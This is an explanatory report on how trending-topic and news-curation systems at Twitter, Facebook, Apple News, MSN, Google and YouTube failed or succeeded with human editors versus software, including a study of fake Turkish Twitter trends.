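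At its lowest share price, United had lost about $1.2 billion in market value, and the five airlines that Carvalho and colleagues examined had together lost about $3.5 billion. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, so people who had sold at the bottom kept their losses. United's shares recovered more slowly than they had fallen, and didn't return to the level that the economists' model predicted until the seventh day after the episode.

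### Fake trends for sale

Some people learned to produce bursts on purpose, using coordinated or automated accounts to make a topic look popular. In Turkey, agencies sold these fake trends. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) measured how common they were on Twitter.

The researchers opened an account as bait and signed it up for a free-follower scheme that they suspected of stealing passwords. The account soon began posting and deleting tweets, 563 in six months. Each combined a phrase that was about to trend with a string of words from a Turkish word list, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". This gave the researchers a pattern to look for in a public archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions.

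The researchers counted a trend as fake if it met two conditions. The archive had to hold at least four deleted nonsense tweets about it, which implies around 400 on all of Twitter, and the accounts had to have deleted more than 45% of the nonsense tweets about it. The researchers tested this rule on 851 hand-labelled trends they had set aside. It flagged no genuine trends and missed about 1% of the fake ones. When they applied it to the period from June 2015 to September 2019, they found 19,485 fake-trend phrases and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them.

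Deleting the posts didn't remove the trend because Twitter's software counted each post when it appeared and never checked whether it still existed. In 71% of the cases the researchers could time, the accounts had deleted every post before the phrase reached the list, so readers who clicked on it found no trace of how it got there. Twitter's other defences probably missed the attacks because each account posted only once per phrase and the random words made every tweet look different.

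Fake trends made up 19.7% of Twitter's global top ten on an average day, and 47.5% of the top five in Turkey. Elmas and colleagues give the global figure as "at least 20%" because they could see only 1% of tweets. But they measured these shares over eleven weeks in the summer of 2019, starting five days before a contested rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, so the period may not have been typical. Elmas (2023) found in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* that the Turkish share had fallen to 21% in 2020.

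Politicians were a minority of the customers for fake trends. Of 6,566 fake-trend phrases from 2019, about a third were advertisements, largely for betting sites, and 1,219 were appeals to the government, often for jobs. Only 802 were about party politics, and the same networks of accounts promoted slogans for both the ruling party and its main rival.

Fake trends typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts that caused them, whereas other trends took a median of 63 minutes. A detector that looked at timing and deletions could have caught many of the fakes, and the researchers urged Twitter to penalise trends for deleted tweets. But a detector for manipulation would miss false rumours that people spread sincerely. Speed alone doesn't prove manipulation either, because news of a real earthquake can also fill a trends list within minutes.

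The researchers notified Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021. Elmas's follow-up raised the totals to about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts by the end of 2022. Twitter had removed or locked the accounts in large batches several times, but the attackers replaced them, often with accounts kept in reserve. In February 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, about 200 accounts pushed a Turkish phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" to eighth place worldwide. The attacks were still going on that April.

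It is unclear how much of this still works. X's page describing its trends system, which was still online in June 2026, mentions filters against bots and spam but does not mention deleted posts. The filter on new accounts would have stopped only part of the older attacks. In Elmas's follow-up, 65% of the accounts that Twitter had not suspended were more than a year old when they first took part, and many accounts in the first study apparently belonged to real people whose passwords had been stolen.

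### When a language model explains the burst

Readers of a bare list of trends want to know why each topic is trending. When Twitter's *Adding more context to trends* announced written descriptions of trends in 2020, users had asked "why is this trending?" more than half a million times in a year. Twitter's curators were to write "clearly sourced" explanations. When Grok writes the explanation instead, it has to supply a cause that a burst detector doesn't provide.

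People can also mistake a manufactured trend for a genuine one, even with far more time to examine it than software has. On 3 September 2018, a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" reached Turkey's trends list. Automated accounts had put it there and deleted their posts. Real users then reacted, many of them angrily, and the media covered the controversy. At least five academic studies later attributed the hashtag to genuine users, and one said people had launched it because they feared a new wave of migration. The researchers had read only the tweets that remained, not the deleted ones that started the trend.

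A language model that reads only the surviving posts would probably make the same mistake. X is better placed than those researchers because it can record which posts users delete and how quickly. It could give Grok that information or use it to keep the topic off the list. X's public descriptions don't indicate that it does either.

Ordinary false alarms also become more serious when a model writes about each trend. If #lunch appears on a list by mistake, readers can ignore it. But a model that has to explain why lunch is trending will find thousands of posts about lunch, and it may well write a story based on a few lively ones, much as Grok has written news based on jokes.

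The published story then affects the count. In the United case, Tribune Company said that traffic to the old article grew throughout Sunday, mostly from Google, which could only have helped keep it on the most-viewed list. X uses clicks on trends to train the models that rank them. People who read that the Port Ansel dam had burst would click on the story and post about it, and the detector would count those posts too.

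## What did Facebook's editors do, and what happened after they left?

Facebook launched Trending in 2014 as a list of headlines beside its main news feed, hoping to attract people who went to Twitter for breaking news. That summer, users complained that the site was full of Ice Bucket Challenge videos, in which people tipped iced water over themselves for charity, but had nothing about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police shooting of Michael Brown. Engadget (2016) cites the Guardian's report that Facebook then "backed away from a pure-algorithm approach".

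If that report is right, Facebook turned to human judgement mainly because the software was leaving out important news. Burst detection tends to miss topics that people discuss steadily, such as #wikileaks on Twitter. In December 2014, the Black Lives Matter movement's hashtags didn't surface on Facebook. BBC's *Facebook to update Trending Topics* reports that Facebook's staff didn't add the hashtags by hand either, but added the topic "Ferguson" to compensate.

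### From the queue to the list

In May 2016 Facebook published the 28-page guidelines its curators followed, after the Guardian obtained a similar document. Osofsky, a company vice-president, summarised the guidelines in *Information About Trending Topics*, which describes how software added topics to a queue and people then sorted them.

Topics entered the queue in two ways. Burst detection supplied what the guidelines called "organic" topics, and software scanned news sites' headlines for "external" topics, which users might not be discussing yet. A former curator quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook* said the idea was "to push more hard news into people's feeds".

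A curator then had to confirm that each topic concerned a current event. About 40% of the topics in the queue failed this check. Facebook later told the US Senate that the share was "as much as half", counting duplicates. Most of the rejects were ordinary words that many people were using for unrelated reasons. One week's rejects included "braised", "DVD" and "#weekend". Curators also set aside stories that people were still discussing after two days although nothing new had happened. A rejected topic usually stayed out for 24 hours, then came back for a second review if it was still popular.

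Sometimes the event was real but the software had given it a poor label. When a hurricane hit the Mexican resort of Cabo San Lucas, the queue might contain "Baja" and "Cabo", and a curator could substitute "#Odile", the name of the storm. Internally, Facebook called this "injecting" a topic and called rejecting one "blacklisting". It changed both terms soon after they became public.

The strictest check applied to the description the curator wrote. At least three outlets, from a list of more than a thousand, had to have reported the information in it. Curators were also supposed to verify topics independently, for instance by checking Google News, according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. They could reject the article the software picked for a topic if it was "biased", "clickbait"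 or irrelevant.

Finally, the curator looked at ten major outlets to judge how important the topic was. TheBlaze's *Leaked documents shed light on how Facebook selects trending topics* (2016) reports that a "national story" had to lead at least five of the ten sites, which included BBC News and CNN. A higher importance level made a topic more likely to appear in each user's personalised list.

Former curators say this process stopped a lot of hoaxes. Adam Schrader, who worked on the team for four months until August 2016, said in Digiday's *'A petri dish of bullshit'* that fake stories turned up in the queue "almost daily". A curator from 2015 also recalled checking and suppressing hoaxes, including a video of an eagle flying off with a child. Both had an interest in showing that the team had been useful. But the Post saw something similar in Signal, a Facebook product that displayed topics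 before and after approval, and described the unapproved list as a jumble of place names, sports teams and conspiracies.

A false report of the actor Macaulay Culkin's death still reached the trending sections of both Facebook and Twitter in 2014, according to The Independent's *Macaulay Culkin death hoax*, though it is unclear whether a Facebook curator approved it. The rule could also fail when several outlets repeated a false story from one source. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC both carried AP's false story about Netflix's earnings in 2015, so a curator who found it at all three outlets could have approved it under the rule, provided all three were on the list.

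### The charge of bias

Gizmodo, a technology site, had started the controversy a few days before Facebook published its guidelines. In its report, former curators said that members of the team routinely kept conservative news off the list even when it was popular, and that managers had told curators to insert stories that weren't trending.

The evidence for the second claim was better. Facebook's vice-president of search, Tom Stocky, replied that "we do not insert stories artificially into trending topics". Two days later Osofsky disclosed that the software scanned news sites, which did add topics to the queue that had not become popular on Facebook. He defended the process by saying that curators could only relabel topics the software had already found. That may be accurate, but Facebook described Trending as topics that had "recently become popular on Facebook", and few users who read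 that would have guessed that the software also scanned news sites.

The accusation about conservative news relied on one anonymous person who described their own leanings as conservative, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook reveals its trending topics are curated by humans*. Facebook denied it, and Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate committee that oversees communications, asked the company for an explanation. On 23 May, Facebook's general counsel replied that a two-week internal investigation had found "no evidence of systematic political bias" (Stretch, 2016, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*). The company had interviewed current and former reviewers and analysed 3,000 of their decisions. It found that they approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates", but it could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional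 bias.

Equal approval rates are good evidence against a crude policy of suppression. They are weaker evidence against a subtle slant, because they don't show how many topics on each side deserved approval. Suppose curators approved 60 out of 100 conservative topics and 60 out of 100 liberal ones. If 70 of the conservative topics were real news and only 60 of the liberal ones were, curators unfairly rejected at least ten conservative topics despite the equal rates. Equal rates could hide a bias against liberal topics in the same way. They also wouldn't reveal delays in approving topics from one side. And the rates came from Facebook's investigation of itself, not from an independent review.

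A former curator who spoke to Digiday after the layoffs agreed with Gizmodo about the slant. Digiday's *Best of the week* quotes the curator as saying that 90% of the team identified as liberal, including the copy editors, who had the final say on topics. A story from a source that a liberal reviewer might find less credible, such as Breitbart, needed more confirmation from other sources. Whether this was bias or reasonable caution depends on how reliable those sources were, which neither Facebook nor the curator measured.

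The rules could also have produced a slant that no curator intended. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Facebook admitted that its guidance before July 2015 had in some cases "prevented or delayed acceptance of topics that were not covered by major news organizations". A story that began on small sites, whether right-wing or left-wing, would have had to wait until bigger outlets picked it up. The list of a thousand outlets included prominent conservative ones, such as Fox News, the Drudge Report and the Daily Caller, but a longer list doesn't help a story that only one or two outlets on it have covered.

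Any rule that waits for established outlets will delay true reports. In Port Ansel, the rule would have kept the false report of a burst dam out of the description, but if the dam had burst, it would have held back the news until three newsrooms had confirmed it.

Facebook responded by giving up the lists. Stretch announced in his letter that the company would stop using the thousand outlets, the news feeds and the ten major sites "to identify, validate or assess the importance of particular topics". He also promised refresher training and closer supervision for the reviewers. Facebook thus announced the end of the best-defined part of its old acceptance rule three months before the curators left.

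### 26 August 2016

On a Friday in late August, Facebook cut each entry on the list to a name, such as "NASA" or "#PhelpsFace", and the number of people talking about it. Readers who hovered over the name or clicked on it saw a news article that software had chosen, with an excerpt. Facebook said it wanted Trending to cover more topics in more countries, which would be hard if people had to write the summaries. It said it had made the change sooner than planned because of feedback earlier in the year, and that its staff would now "make fewer individual decisions about topics".

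The contractors who had done the writing were told at 4 p.m. that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by 5, according to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*. Quartz put their number at 15 to 18. The later figure of 26 consists of 19 curators and seven copy editors, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*. The first reports probably counted only the curators and missed at least one. The Guardian's May figure of as few as 12 people came from leaked documents and may describe an earlier period.

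After the editors left, an algorithm ran Trending, but people still reviewed the topics. Quartz reported that these reviewers were engineers. In BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And Replaces Them With An Algorithm*, a Facebook spokesperson described them more vaguely as a team "with an emphasis on operations and technical skill sets".

The reviewers' instructions were very different from the curators'. Lichterman (2016) quotes the new guidelines, which made reviewers "responsible for accepting all algorithmically detected topics that reflect real-world events". The Post found that a topic met this standard if it had three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts. Reviewers no longer vetted the articles' web addresses.

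The results were odd from the first weekend. In an article that cur.at (2016) reproduces, The Verge's Nick Statt described a video of a dog greeting its owner after two years apart that appeared under "Watch Dogs 2", the name of a video game about hacking. The curators had routinely corrected such labels. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Trending News Is A Total Mess* reported that the singer Beyoncé appeared in the politics section because of a performance at an awards show.

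### Megyn Kelly under both rules

Two days after the change, the name of Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly began to trend. People who hovered over it saw the headline "Fox News Exposes Traitor Megyn Kelly, Kicks Her Out For Backing Hillary". Fox had not fired Kelly, and she had not endorsed Hillary Clinton.

The Washington Post traced the article back through its sources in a piece that NDTV Gadgets 360 reprinted as *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. The site Ending the Fed had copied a post from National Insider Politics, which had taken it from a third site, Conservative 101, and all three used the same headline. Conservative 101's post was three paragraphs long and cited one real piece of reporting, a Vanity Fair article about Fox's efforts to keep Kelly. Kelly and another presenter, Bill O'Reilly, had contracts due to expire the following year,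 and an anonymous executive at a rival company had suggested that Fox might be able to keep only one of them. The article that reached Facebook's list presented this speculation as news that Fox had dismissed Kelly.

The topic stayed up from Sunday evening until about 9:30 on Monday morning, Eastern time. The Washington Times (2016) wrote that the story had been approved automatically, but the Facebook statement it printed contradicts this. Osofsky said there had been enough relevant articles and posts, and that the review team "accepted it thinking it was a real-world topic". The team looked again and decided it was a hoax. According to The Ringer's *Sometimes, the bots can’t fix it* (2016), the reviewers were following their new guidelines when they checked that posts about Kelly existed but not whether the posts were true.

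The table compares the rule that Facebook published in May 2016 with the one that the Post reported after the August change.

| | Rule published in May 2016 | Rule from 26 August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real event? | A curator confirms it | A reviewer confirms it |
| Coverage needed | Three of more than 1,000 listed outlets, for the facts in the description | Three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts |
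| Featured article | Software picks it, and a curator can reject it | Software picks it, and reviewers don't vet it |
| The topic "Megyn Kelly" | Probably passes, because of the contract negotiations | Passes |
| The claim that Fox fired Kelly | Fails, unless three listed outlets have made the same mistake | Appears as the headline |

The three copies of the article would have met the new rule by themselves, even though they amounted to a single source that had exaggerated a magazine story. It is not known whether the reviewer counted them. There must have been many other recent articles about Kelly, including accurate ones, and those would have counted too.

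The topic was only a name, "Megyn Kelly", and the false claim was in the headline of the article attached to it. The name was a valid trending topic that weekend, and a curator might have accepted it and written a line about the contract. Under the old system, a person had to find support for whatever Facebook told readers about a topic. After 26 August, reviewers approved the name, and software attached an article that no one was responsible for checking.

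### Eight stories in sixteen days

The Post wanted to know whether the Kelly story was a fluke, so its journalists logged every news story that trended on four Facebook accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September 2016. This covered 16 days, excluding weekends and Labor Day. The journalists found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate". Press releases, blog posts and links to the iTunes store also trended regularly.

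One of the eight claimed that an administrator at Clemson University had made a praying man leave the campus, which the university refuted. Another described the new iPhone's magical features and came from a satirical site with "fakingnews" in its web address, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint that the story was satire. Less than a week later, Facebook promoted a story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, from SportsPickle, another satirical site.

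On 9 September the list carried a British tabloid's story that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been a "controlled demolition". The fifteenth anniversary was two days away, so the attacks were presumably a genuine topic of discussion. As with Kelly, the problem was the article, but Facebook took down the topic as well. "We're aware a hoax article showed up there," a spokesman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article*, calling the removal a temporary step.

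The audit shows that the Kelly story was not an isolated mistake, but it doesn't give an error rate because the Post didn't report how many different stories trended on the four accounts. Eight bad stories would be 2% of 400, or 0.2% of 4,000. The journalists said they had probably missed some hoaxes, since Facebook personalised the list and they weren't watching at night or at weekends. Eight is therefore a minimum for what Facebook showed its users in those weeks.

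The audit also doesn't measure an increase in hoaxes, because nobody kept a similar log while the curators were there. The Culkin hoax proves that some got through even then. A record of Signal's lists before and after approval would have shown how many hoaxes the reviewers were removing. The closest thing to a comparison with the earlier period is after-the-fact testimony, such as a former Trending team member's comment to the Post that the fake stories were "beyond predictable".

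Facebook had not announced any plans to change the reviewers' guidelines. It was counting on better software, and Adam Mosseri, a vice-president, said the company was working on automatic filters for hoaxes and parody, similar to the filters in its main news feed. The Kelly story kept circulating elsewhere on the site. On 10 September, Conservative 101 posted it again under almost the same headline, according to Poynter (2016), and that post drew 13,000 reactions.

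### Repairs and closure

Facebook announced a bigger fix in January 2017. Until then, a single popular post or article could make a topic trend. In *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, Cathcart explained that the software would now consider how many publishers were posting articles about the same topic and how much engagement those articles got as a group. Reviewers would still check that topics represented real events. The system would also consider users' reports that a story was fake.

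This brought back part of the old rule in a weaker form. Facebook again looked for coverage by several outlets, but Cathcart mentions no list of approved outlets and no test of whether they had copied from one another. Three publishers, Conservative 101, National Insider Politics and Ending the Fed, had run the Kelly story, so it might have passed again, depending on how many outlets the software required and how it weighed them.

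Facebook also put a publisher's headline under each topic, so readers no longer had to hover to see it. Software chose the headline based on engagement with the article and its publisher, and on whether other articles linked to it. Links might have helped in the Kelly case, because a site that recycles a story sometimes links to the original source, which here was Vanity Fair. But engagement would probably have favoured the hoax. A bad choice by the software was also now more visible to readers.

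The third change was that everyone in a region would see the same list, which Facebook said was meant to keep people from missing important topics. A useful side effect was that one person could now see a region's whole list, which the Post could not do with its four accounts. But a hoax that made the list would reach everyone in the region. By April 2017 the changes had spread from the United States to Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) says that Facebook improved the algorithm over time, but without a second audit it is hard to say by how much.

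Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman, the company's head of news products, explained in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that the feature was available in only five countries, produced less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, and, according to Facebook's research, had become "less and less useful" to people. News was also moving to mobile phones and video.

Those reasons are believable, since Trending had always been hard to find in Facebook's mobile apps and most people who got news on Facebook got it from the main feed. Columbia Journalism Review suspected that the years of controversy had also played a part, and Associated Press' *Facebook Kills ‘Trending’ Topics, Tests Breaking News Label* (2018) reported the company's explanation alongside the feature's history of fake news and political complaints. A former curator had told Digiday in 2016 that Facebook would probably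 "get rid of the product altogether" once users noticed the drop in quality. Low use and poor quality are hard to separate as causes, because people tend to stop using a list with little worth reading.

### The missing people or the weaker rule?

Facebook replaced the curators with engineers and relaxed the acceptance rule at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change caused the failures that followed. Separating the two effects would require testing curators under the new rule or engineers under the old one, and Facebook did neither.

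The Kelly case suggests that the acceptance rule was mainly at fault. A person reviewed and approved the topic, and Facebook explained that it "met the conditions for acceptance". An experienced editor following the same instructions exactly would have had to accept it too. The Post also thought the guidelines were largely to blame. In October 2016, BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why Facebook's Trending Algorithm Keeps Promoting Fake News* observed that the review team "keeps siding with the algorithm's choices", as one would expect from people told to accept nearly everything.

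But it also mattered who reviewed the topics. Statt wrote that the person who approved the Kelly topic was not well versed in political news. Someone who followed American politics for a living would have known that if Fox had fired one of its biggest stars during a presidential campaign, news sites across the country would have led with the story within minutes. That person might well have ignored the guidelines, or at least asked a colleague. Schrader similarly argued that journalists had "the news judgment to know what is real and what isn't".

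In May 2016, Stretch promised to drop the lists of outlets, and the curators stayed until late August. If Facebook dropped the lists promptly, the curators worked for some weeks without the list of a thousand, and no hoax from that period appears in the reports on the August failures. This suggests that competent people with a duty to verify could manage without an official list. The evidence is thin, because the Post hadn't yet started its log and reporters had less reason to look for hoaxes before the layoffs.

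The weaker rule probably did more of the damage, although the old rule could hardly have worked without people who knew how to apply it. To write a description of "Megyn Kelly", a curator had to find out why everyone was talking about her, which meant reading the coverage and noticing that no serious outlet had reported a dismissal. When Facebook dropped the descriptions to save labour, its staff no longer had to read the coverage.

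Producing Grok's descriptions doesn't involve that task, but X could still require support from several established outlets before publishing a story, as Facebook once did. X would then have to choose the outlets and defend its choice to users and politicians who distrust them. Facebook dropped its list within two weeks of publishing it.

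## Did other news products fail when software replaced editors?

Facebook changed its staff and its acceptance rule at about the same time, and nobody had logged its errors beforehand. Apple provides a cleaner comparison because it used editors and software at the same time. In 2019, editors chose the Top Stories in its Apple News app, and an algorithm chose the Trending Stories in the section below. Both sections covered the same weeks of news for the same readers.

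### Two lists in one app

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, recorded two Apple News lists, one picked by editors and one by an algorithm, for 62 days from 9 March to 9 May 2019. Apple News had more than 85 million monthly users at the time. The editors picked five stories at a time from 100 to 200 pitches a day, while the algorithm filled six places, or four on small phones.

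The researchers first checked whether everyone saw the same Trending Stories. They paid people to take screenshots at the same moment, and they set a simulated iPhone's location to each of the 50 state capitals in turn. The lists matched apart from short delays in updating, so one simulated phone was enough to track what everyone saw.

| | Trending Stories (software) | Top Stories (editors) |
|---|---|---|
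| Stories collected | 3,144 | 1,268 |
| New stories per day | 50.7 | 20.4 |
| Average time on the list | 2.9 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Publishers | 83 | 87 |
| Share from the most common publisher | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| Share from the top three | 45.2% | 23.7% |
| Share from the top ten | 74.8% | 55.7% |
| Evenness (0 to 1) | 0.689 | 0.780 |

The last row is the Shannon equitability index, which measures how evenly a list spreads its stories across publishers. If p is one publisher's share of the stories, then

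evenness = −(sum of p × ln p over all publishers) ÷ ln(number of publishers)

A list that takes half its stories from each of two publishers scores 1, while a list that takes 90% from one and 10% from the other scores 0.47. The gap between Apple's two lists is far too large to be due to chance.

Both lists included about the same number of publishers, and 40 publishers appeared in both. But the software took far more stories from a few of them, including 505 from CNN. The editors also chose stories from regional newspapers, such as the Miami Herald and the Baltimore Sun, when those papers suited the subject, while the software chose none from regional sources.

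To compare subjects, the researchers looked for phrases that were much more common in one list's headlines than in the other's. Trending Stories had "Kate Middleton", "Justin Bieber", "found dead" and "Florida man". The editors' list, Top Stories, had "Affordable Care Act", "border wall" and "Brexit deal". In 2014, Facebook users had complained about a similar shortage of serious news. The editors' list also had gaps. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the best-known members of Congress, was in 12 Trending Stories headlines and no Top Stories headlines.

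Bandy and Diakopoulos did not check whether the stories were true, so their audit is good evidence that Apple's editors chose more varied and more serious news, but no evidence that they chose more accurate news. Some of the difference may also come from the lists' different purposes. Apple meant Trending Stories to show what was popular, and such a list will contain a lot of celebrities whoever compiles it.

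### MSN after 2020

Microsoft's news site, MSN, republishes articles from other outlets and is the default home page of the company's Edge browser. In 2018 it employed more than 800 editors around the world, according to *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff*, a November 2023 CNN report by O'Sullivan and Gordon. In 2020 it began to replace them with software.

In Britain, 27 journalists employed by the news agency PA Media lost their jobs. They had decided which stories to highlight, written headlines, chosen pictures and arranged the page (Tobitt, 2020, *27 jobs lost at PA as Microsoft cancels contract to use AI*). In the United States, Microsoft told about 50 contractors that it wouldn't keep them, and six weeks later it cut dozens of full-time staff, many of them senior (IOL, *Microsoft jettisons MSN jobs moving further away from human editors*).

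The first embarrassing error came about a week after the British cuts became public. MSN illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of her band, Little Mix. Sources at Microsoft said that software had chosen the picture, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*, a reprint of a Guardian article.

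MSN still had human editors that week, but they couldn't stop the software from selecting stories. When it began picking up coverage of the mistake, they had to delete those stories. The company also told them to watch for the Guardian's article and warned that the software might republish it if they deleted it. Like Facebook's reviewers after August 2016, they had little power to keep a bad story out.

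An editor might also have chosen the wrong photograph. Thirlwall, who didn't know that software was involved, blamed "ignorant" media and said the mix-up happened to her and Pinnock so often that it had become "a running joke". Presumably people had made most of those earlier mistakes.

An editor seems less likely to have made MSN's later errors. Nieman Lab quotes a report that the site syndicated articles about Bigfoot and mermaids, then deleted them when journalists pointed them out. In August 2023, its homepage featured a false story that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence for victims of the Maui wildfire. In October, it republished an article that falsely claimed Dean Preston, a San Francisco politician, had resigned after criticism from Elon Musk.

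An obituary of a former basketball player, headlined "Brandon Hunter useless at 42", appeared between those two. Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage* treats it as the product of a plagiarism mill, a site that republishes other people's work in disguise. The obituary contains the phrase "the 56th general decide", which is evidently "the 56th overall pick" with the last two words swapped for rough synonyms. "Useless" probably replaced "dead". MSN's software accepted the publisher and showed the article to readers, though it did not write it.

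Former MSN editors told O'Sullivan and Gordon that stories like these would not have been prominent without automation. The editors had lost their jobs to automation, and CNN, which ran the report, licenses its articles to Microsoft, so neither is neutral. Still, anyone who read even just the headline of the Hunter obituary would have kept it from being published.

But besides replacing editors, Microsoft moved in 2020 to a personalised feed, which an algorithm fits to each reader's interests. The feed featured small sites that disclosed little about who ran them, and one former editor said her team would never have given them prominence. The company refused to say how many editors still worked on the site in 2023. Nobody has counted the errors before and after these changes, and the site has so many articles that a handful of notorious errors can't establish a rate.

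A serious failure came in 2023, when Microsoft's MSN placed an AI-generated poll beside a sound Guardian article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found dead at a school in Sydney. The poll asked readers to guess whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. Some readers blamed the journalists who had written the article. The Guardian's chief executive complained to Microsoft's president, adding that her company had already asked Microsoft not to use experimental generative AI on its journalism. Microsoft then switched off polls on all news articles.

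That error came at the writing step, and using better publishers would not have prevented it. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* now bans AI-generated content that nobody has reviewed, with "very limited exceptions". The policy should block another such poll if Microsoft applies it to its own features, but it would not block a human-written false report of a resignation.

### Twitter's trend writers

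Twitter began adding context to trends in 2020, announcing that it would do so for only "some" trends in 17 countries. Software and the company's curation team together chose a representative tweet to pin to a trend, and the team alone wrote the descriptions. Search Engine Journal looked at the top ten trends around the launch and found a pinned tweet on four of them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns on internet policy, doubted that the process could keep up with viral trends.

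Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its curation team within days. The team's senior members had included a lead for misinformation, elections and crises, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk is axing entire departments at Twitter*.

The best account of what happened next is The Day's *Hate speech rises on Twitter in its largest markets after Musk takeover*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation from January 2023. In Japan, a small team had picked subjects to promote. The Post reviewed posts and found that, with the team gone, the automatic trends had less about politics and more about entertainment. This matches the Apple News result, in a different country and on a different kind of product. Readers disagreed about whether the editors' choices were an improvement. Some Japanese users missed the discussions of infertility, feminism and American bases in Okinawa,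 while another wrote, "No more political topics trending on Twitter. How peaceful".

During an election in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, the team promoted the work of fact-checkers who had debunked posts alleging tampering with ballot boxes. When forged photographs circulated again during the Gujarat state elections in late 2022, the team posted nothing.

Other changes besides the loss of the curators could explain some of this. Within three months, about three-quarters of Twitter's employees had left, along with thousands of contractors who monitored the site for slurs and threats, and Musk had let thousands of banned accounts return. Any of these could have changed what people posted, and therefore what trended. The shift in Japan is the easiest to connect to the curators, because their job there was to choose subjects.

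### Las Vegas and Parkland

Google's Top Stories, a box of news links above ordinary search results, never had editors who approved each item, so it can't show what happens when editors leave. But one of its failures is evidence about the other half of the Facebook problem, the list of acceptable sources.

A gunman killed at least 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas on 1 October 2017. The police said they were looking for a woman who had lived with him. Someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, decided that her ex-husband was the killer, and others spread the claim because his Facebook page suggested he was a liberal. He had nothing to do with the shooting. By the next morning, Top Stories was showing 4chan threads that accused him.

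*After its 4chan slip-up, is it time for Google to drop Top Stories?* (Robertson, 2017) reports Google's explanation, which describes a typical case of burst detection. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the man's name, then suddenly many people did. The software treated this as a sign of breaking news, so it created a Top Stories box and gave fresh pages priority over authoritative ones, but the only fresh pages about him were those that accused him.

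Google said the threads appeared only in the few searches that included the man's name, not in general searches about the shooting. That limited the damage less than it might seem, because most people searching for his name had already heard the rumour and wanted to know if it was true. Google said its software had replaced the threads "within hours".

The threads did not appear in Google News, a separate product, according to a USA Today report carried by 11Alive. The likely reason is a change Google made in 2014. Until then, the news box in search results drew only on Google News, whose publishers Google's staff had reviewed and approved. Google then opened the box to the whole web to present "as diverse a range of voices as possible", according to a spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google’s “In The News” Box Now Lists More Than Traditional News Sites*. The site warned of "unexpected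 surprises" and had already found one, a Reddit thread with a swear word in its title. In 2017, people still decided which publishers entered Google News, while any site could in theory appear in Top Stories, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Top Stories Inclusion Is Algorithmic, No Manual Inclusion*.

On the same morning, Google ran two automated news products, and only the one without an approved list of sites promoted 4chan. This is a single incident, and the products also ranked pages differently. But no ranking formula could have put 4chan into Google News if the site wasn't on its approved list.

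How well an approved list works depends on who is on it. Joe Hoft, a conservative writer, published an article on the Las Vegas rumour under his own name and then retracted it. Facebook's official "safety check" page for the shooting linked to a post from a site called Alt-Right News. A list that included either Hoft or Alt-Right News would have let some of the same speculation through.

YouTube failed in a subtler way four months later. On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. A week later, the top video on YouTube's trending list claimed that David Hogg, a student who had survived, was an actor. It had more than 200,000 views by that morning, according to The Washington Post's *For A Moment, YouTube's Top-Trending Video Was Promoting A Florida Shooting Conspiracy* (2018).

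The video combined real news footage, an interview Hogg had given on an earlier holiday, with a false claim. "Because the video contained footage from an authoritative news source, our system misclassified it," YouTube said in a statement that PolitiFact quotes. YouTube's software apparently did assess the quality of sources, but it credited the video for journalism that the uploader hadn't produced.

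YouTube said it removed the video "as soon as we became aware of it", which was around noon Eastern time. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Blamed Its "System" For Letting A Conspiracy Video* notes that a HuffPost reporter had pointed it out publicly at 9:43 a.m. It seems that for more than two hours, nobody responsible for the list was looking at its first item or at what reporters were writing about it.

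### The case for software

Companies usually defend automation by citing the volume of material. After the Las Vegas shooting, Facebook argued that it had too much content for people to review. A commentary in Fortune (2017) rejected that argument and called on the company to hire "a lot" of editors.

Checking trending topics by hand would take fewer people than one might expect. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) collected 62,940 trends in the United States in 2020, or about 172 a day. If a curator needed 15 minutes to check and describe each one, the work would take 43 hours a day, or five or six shifts. Facebook employed 19 curators in 2016. At the same rate, covering 17 countries would take perhaps a hundred people a day with the necessary languages and local knowledge. That would be a real expense, but a large platform could afford it, and it would be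 lower if the platform described only the trends that matter.

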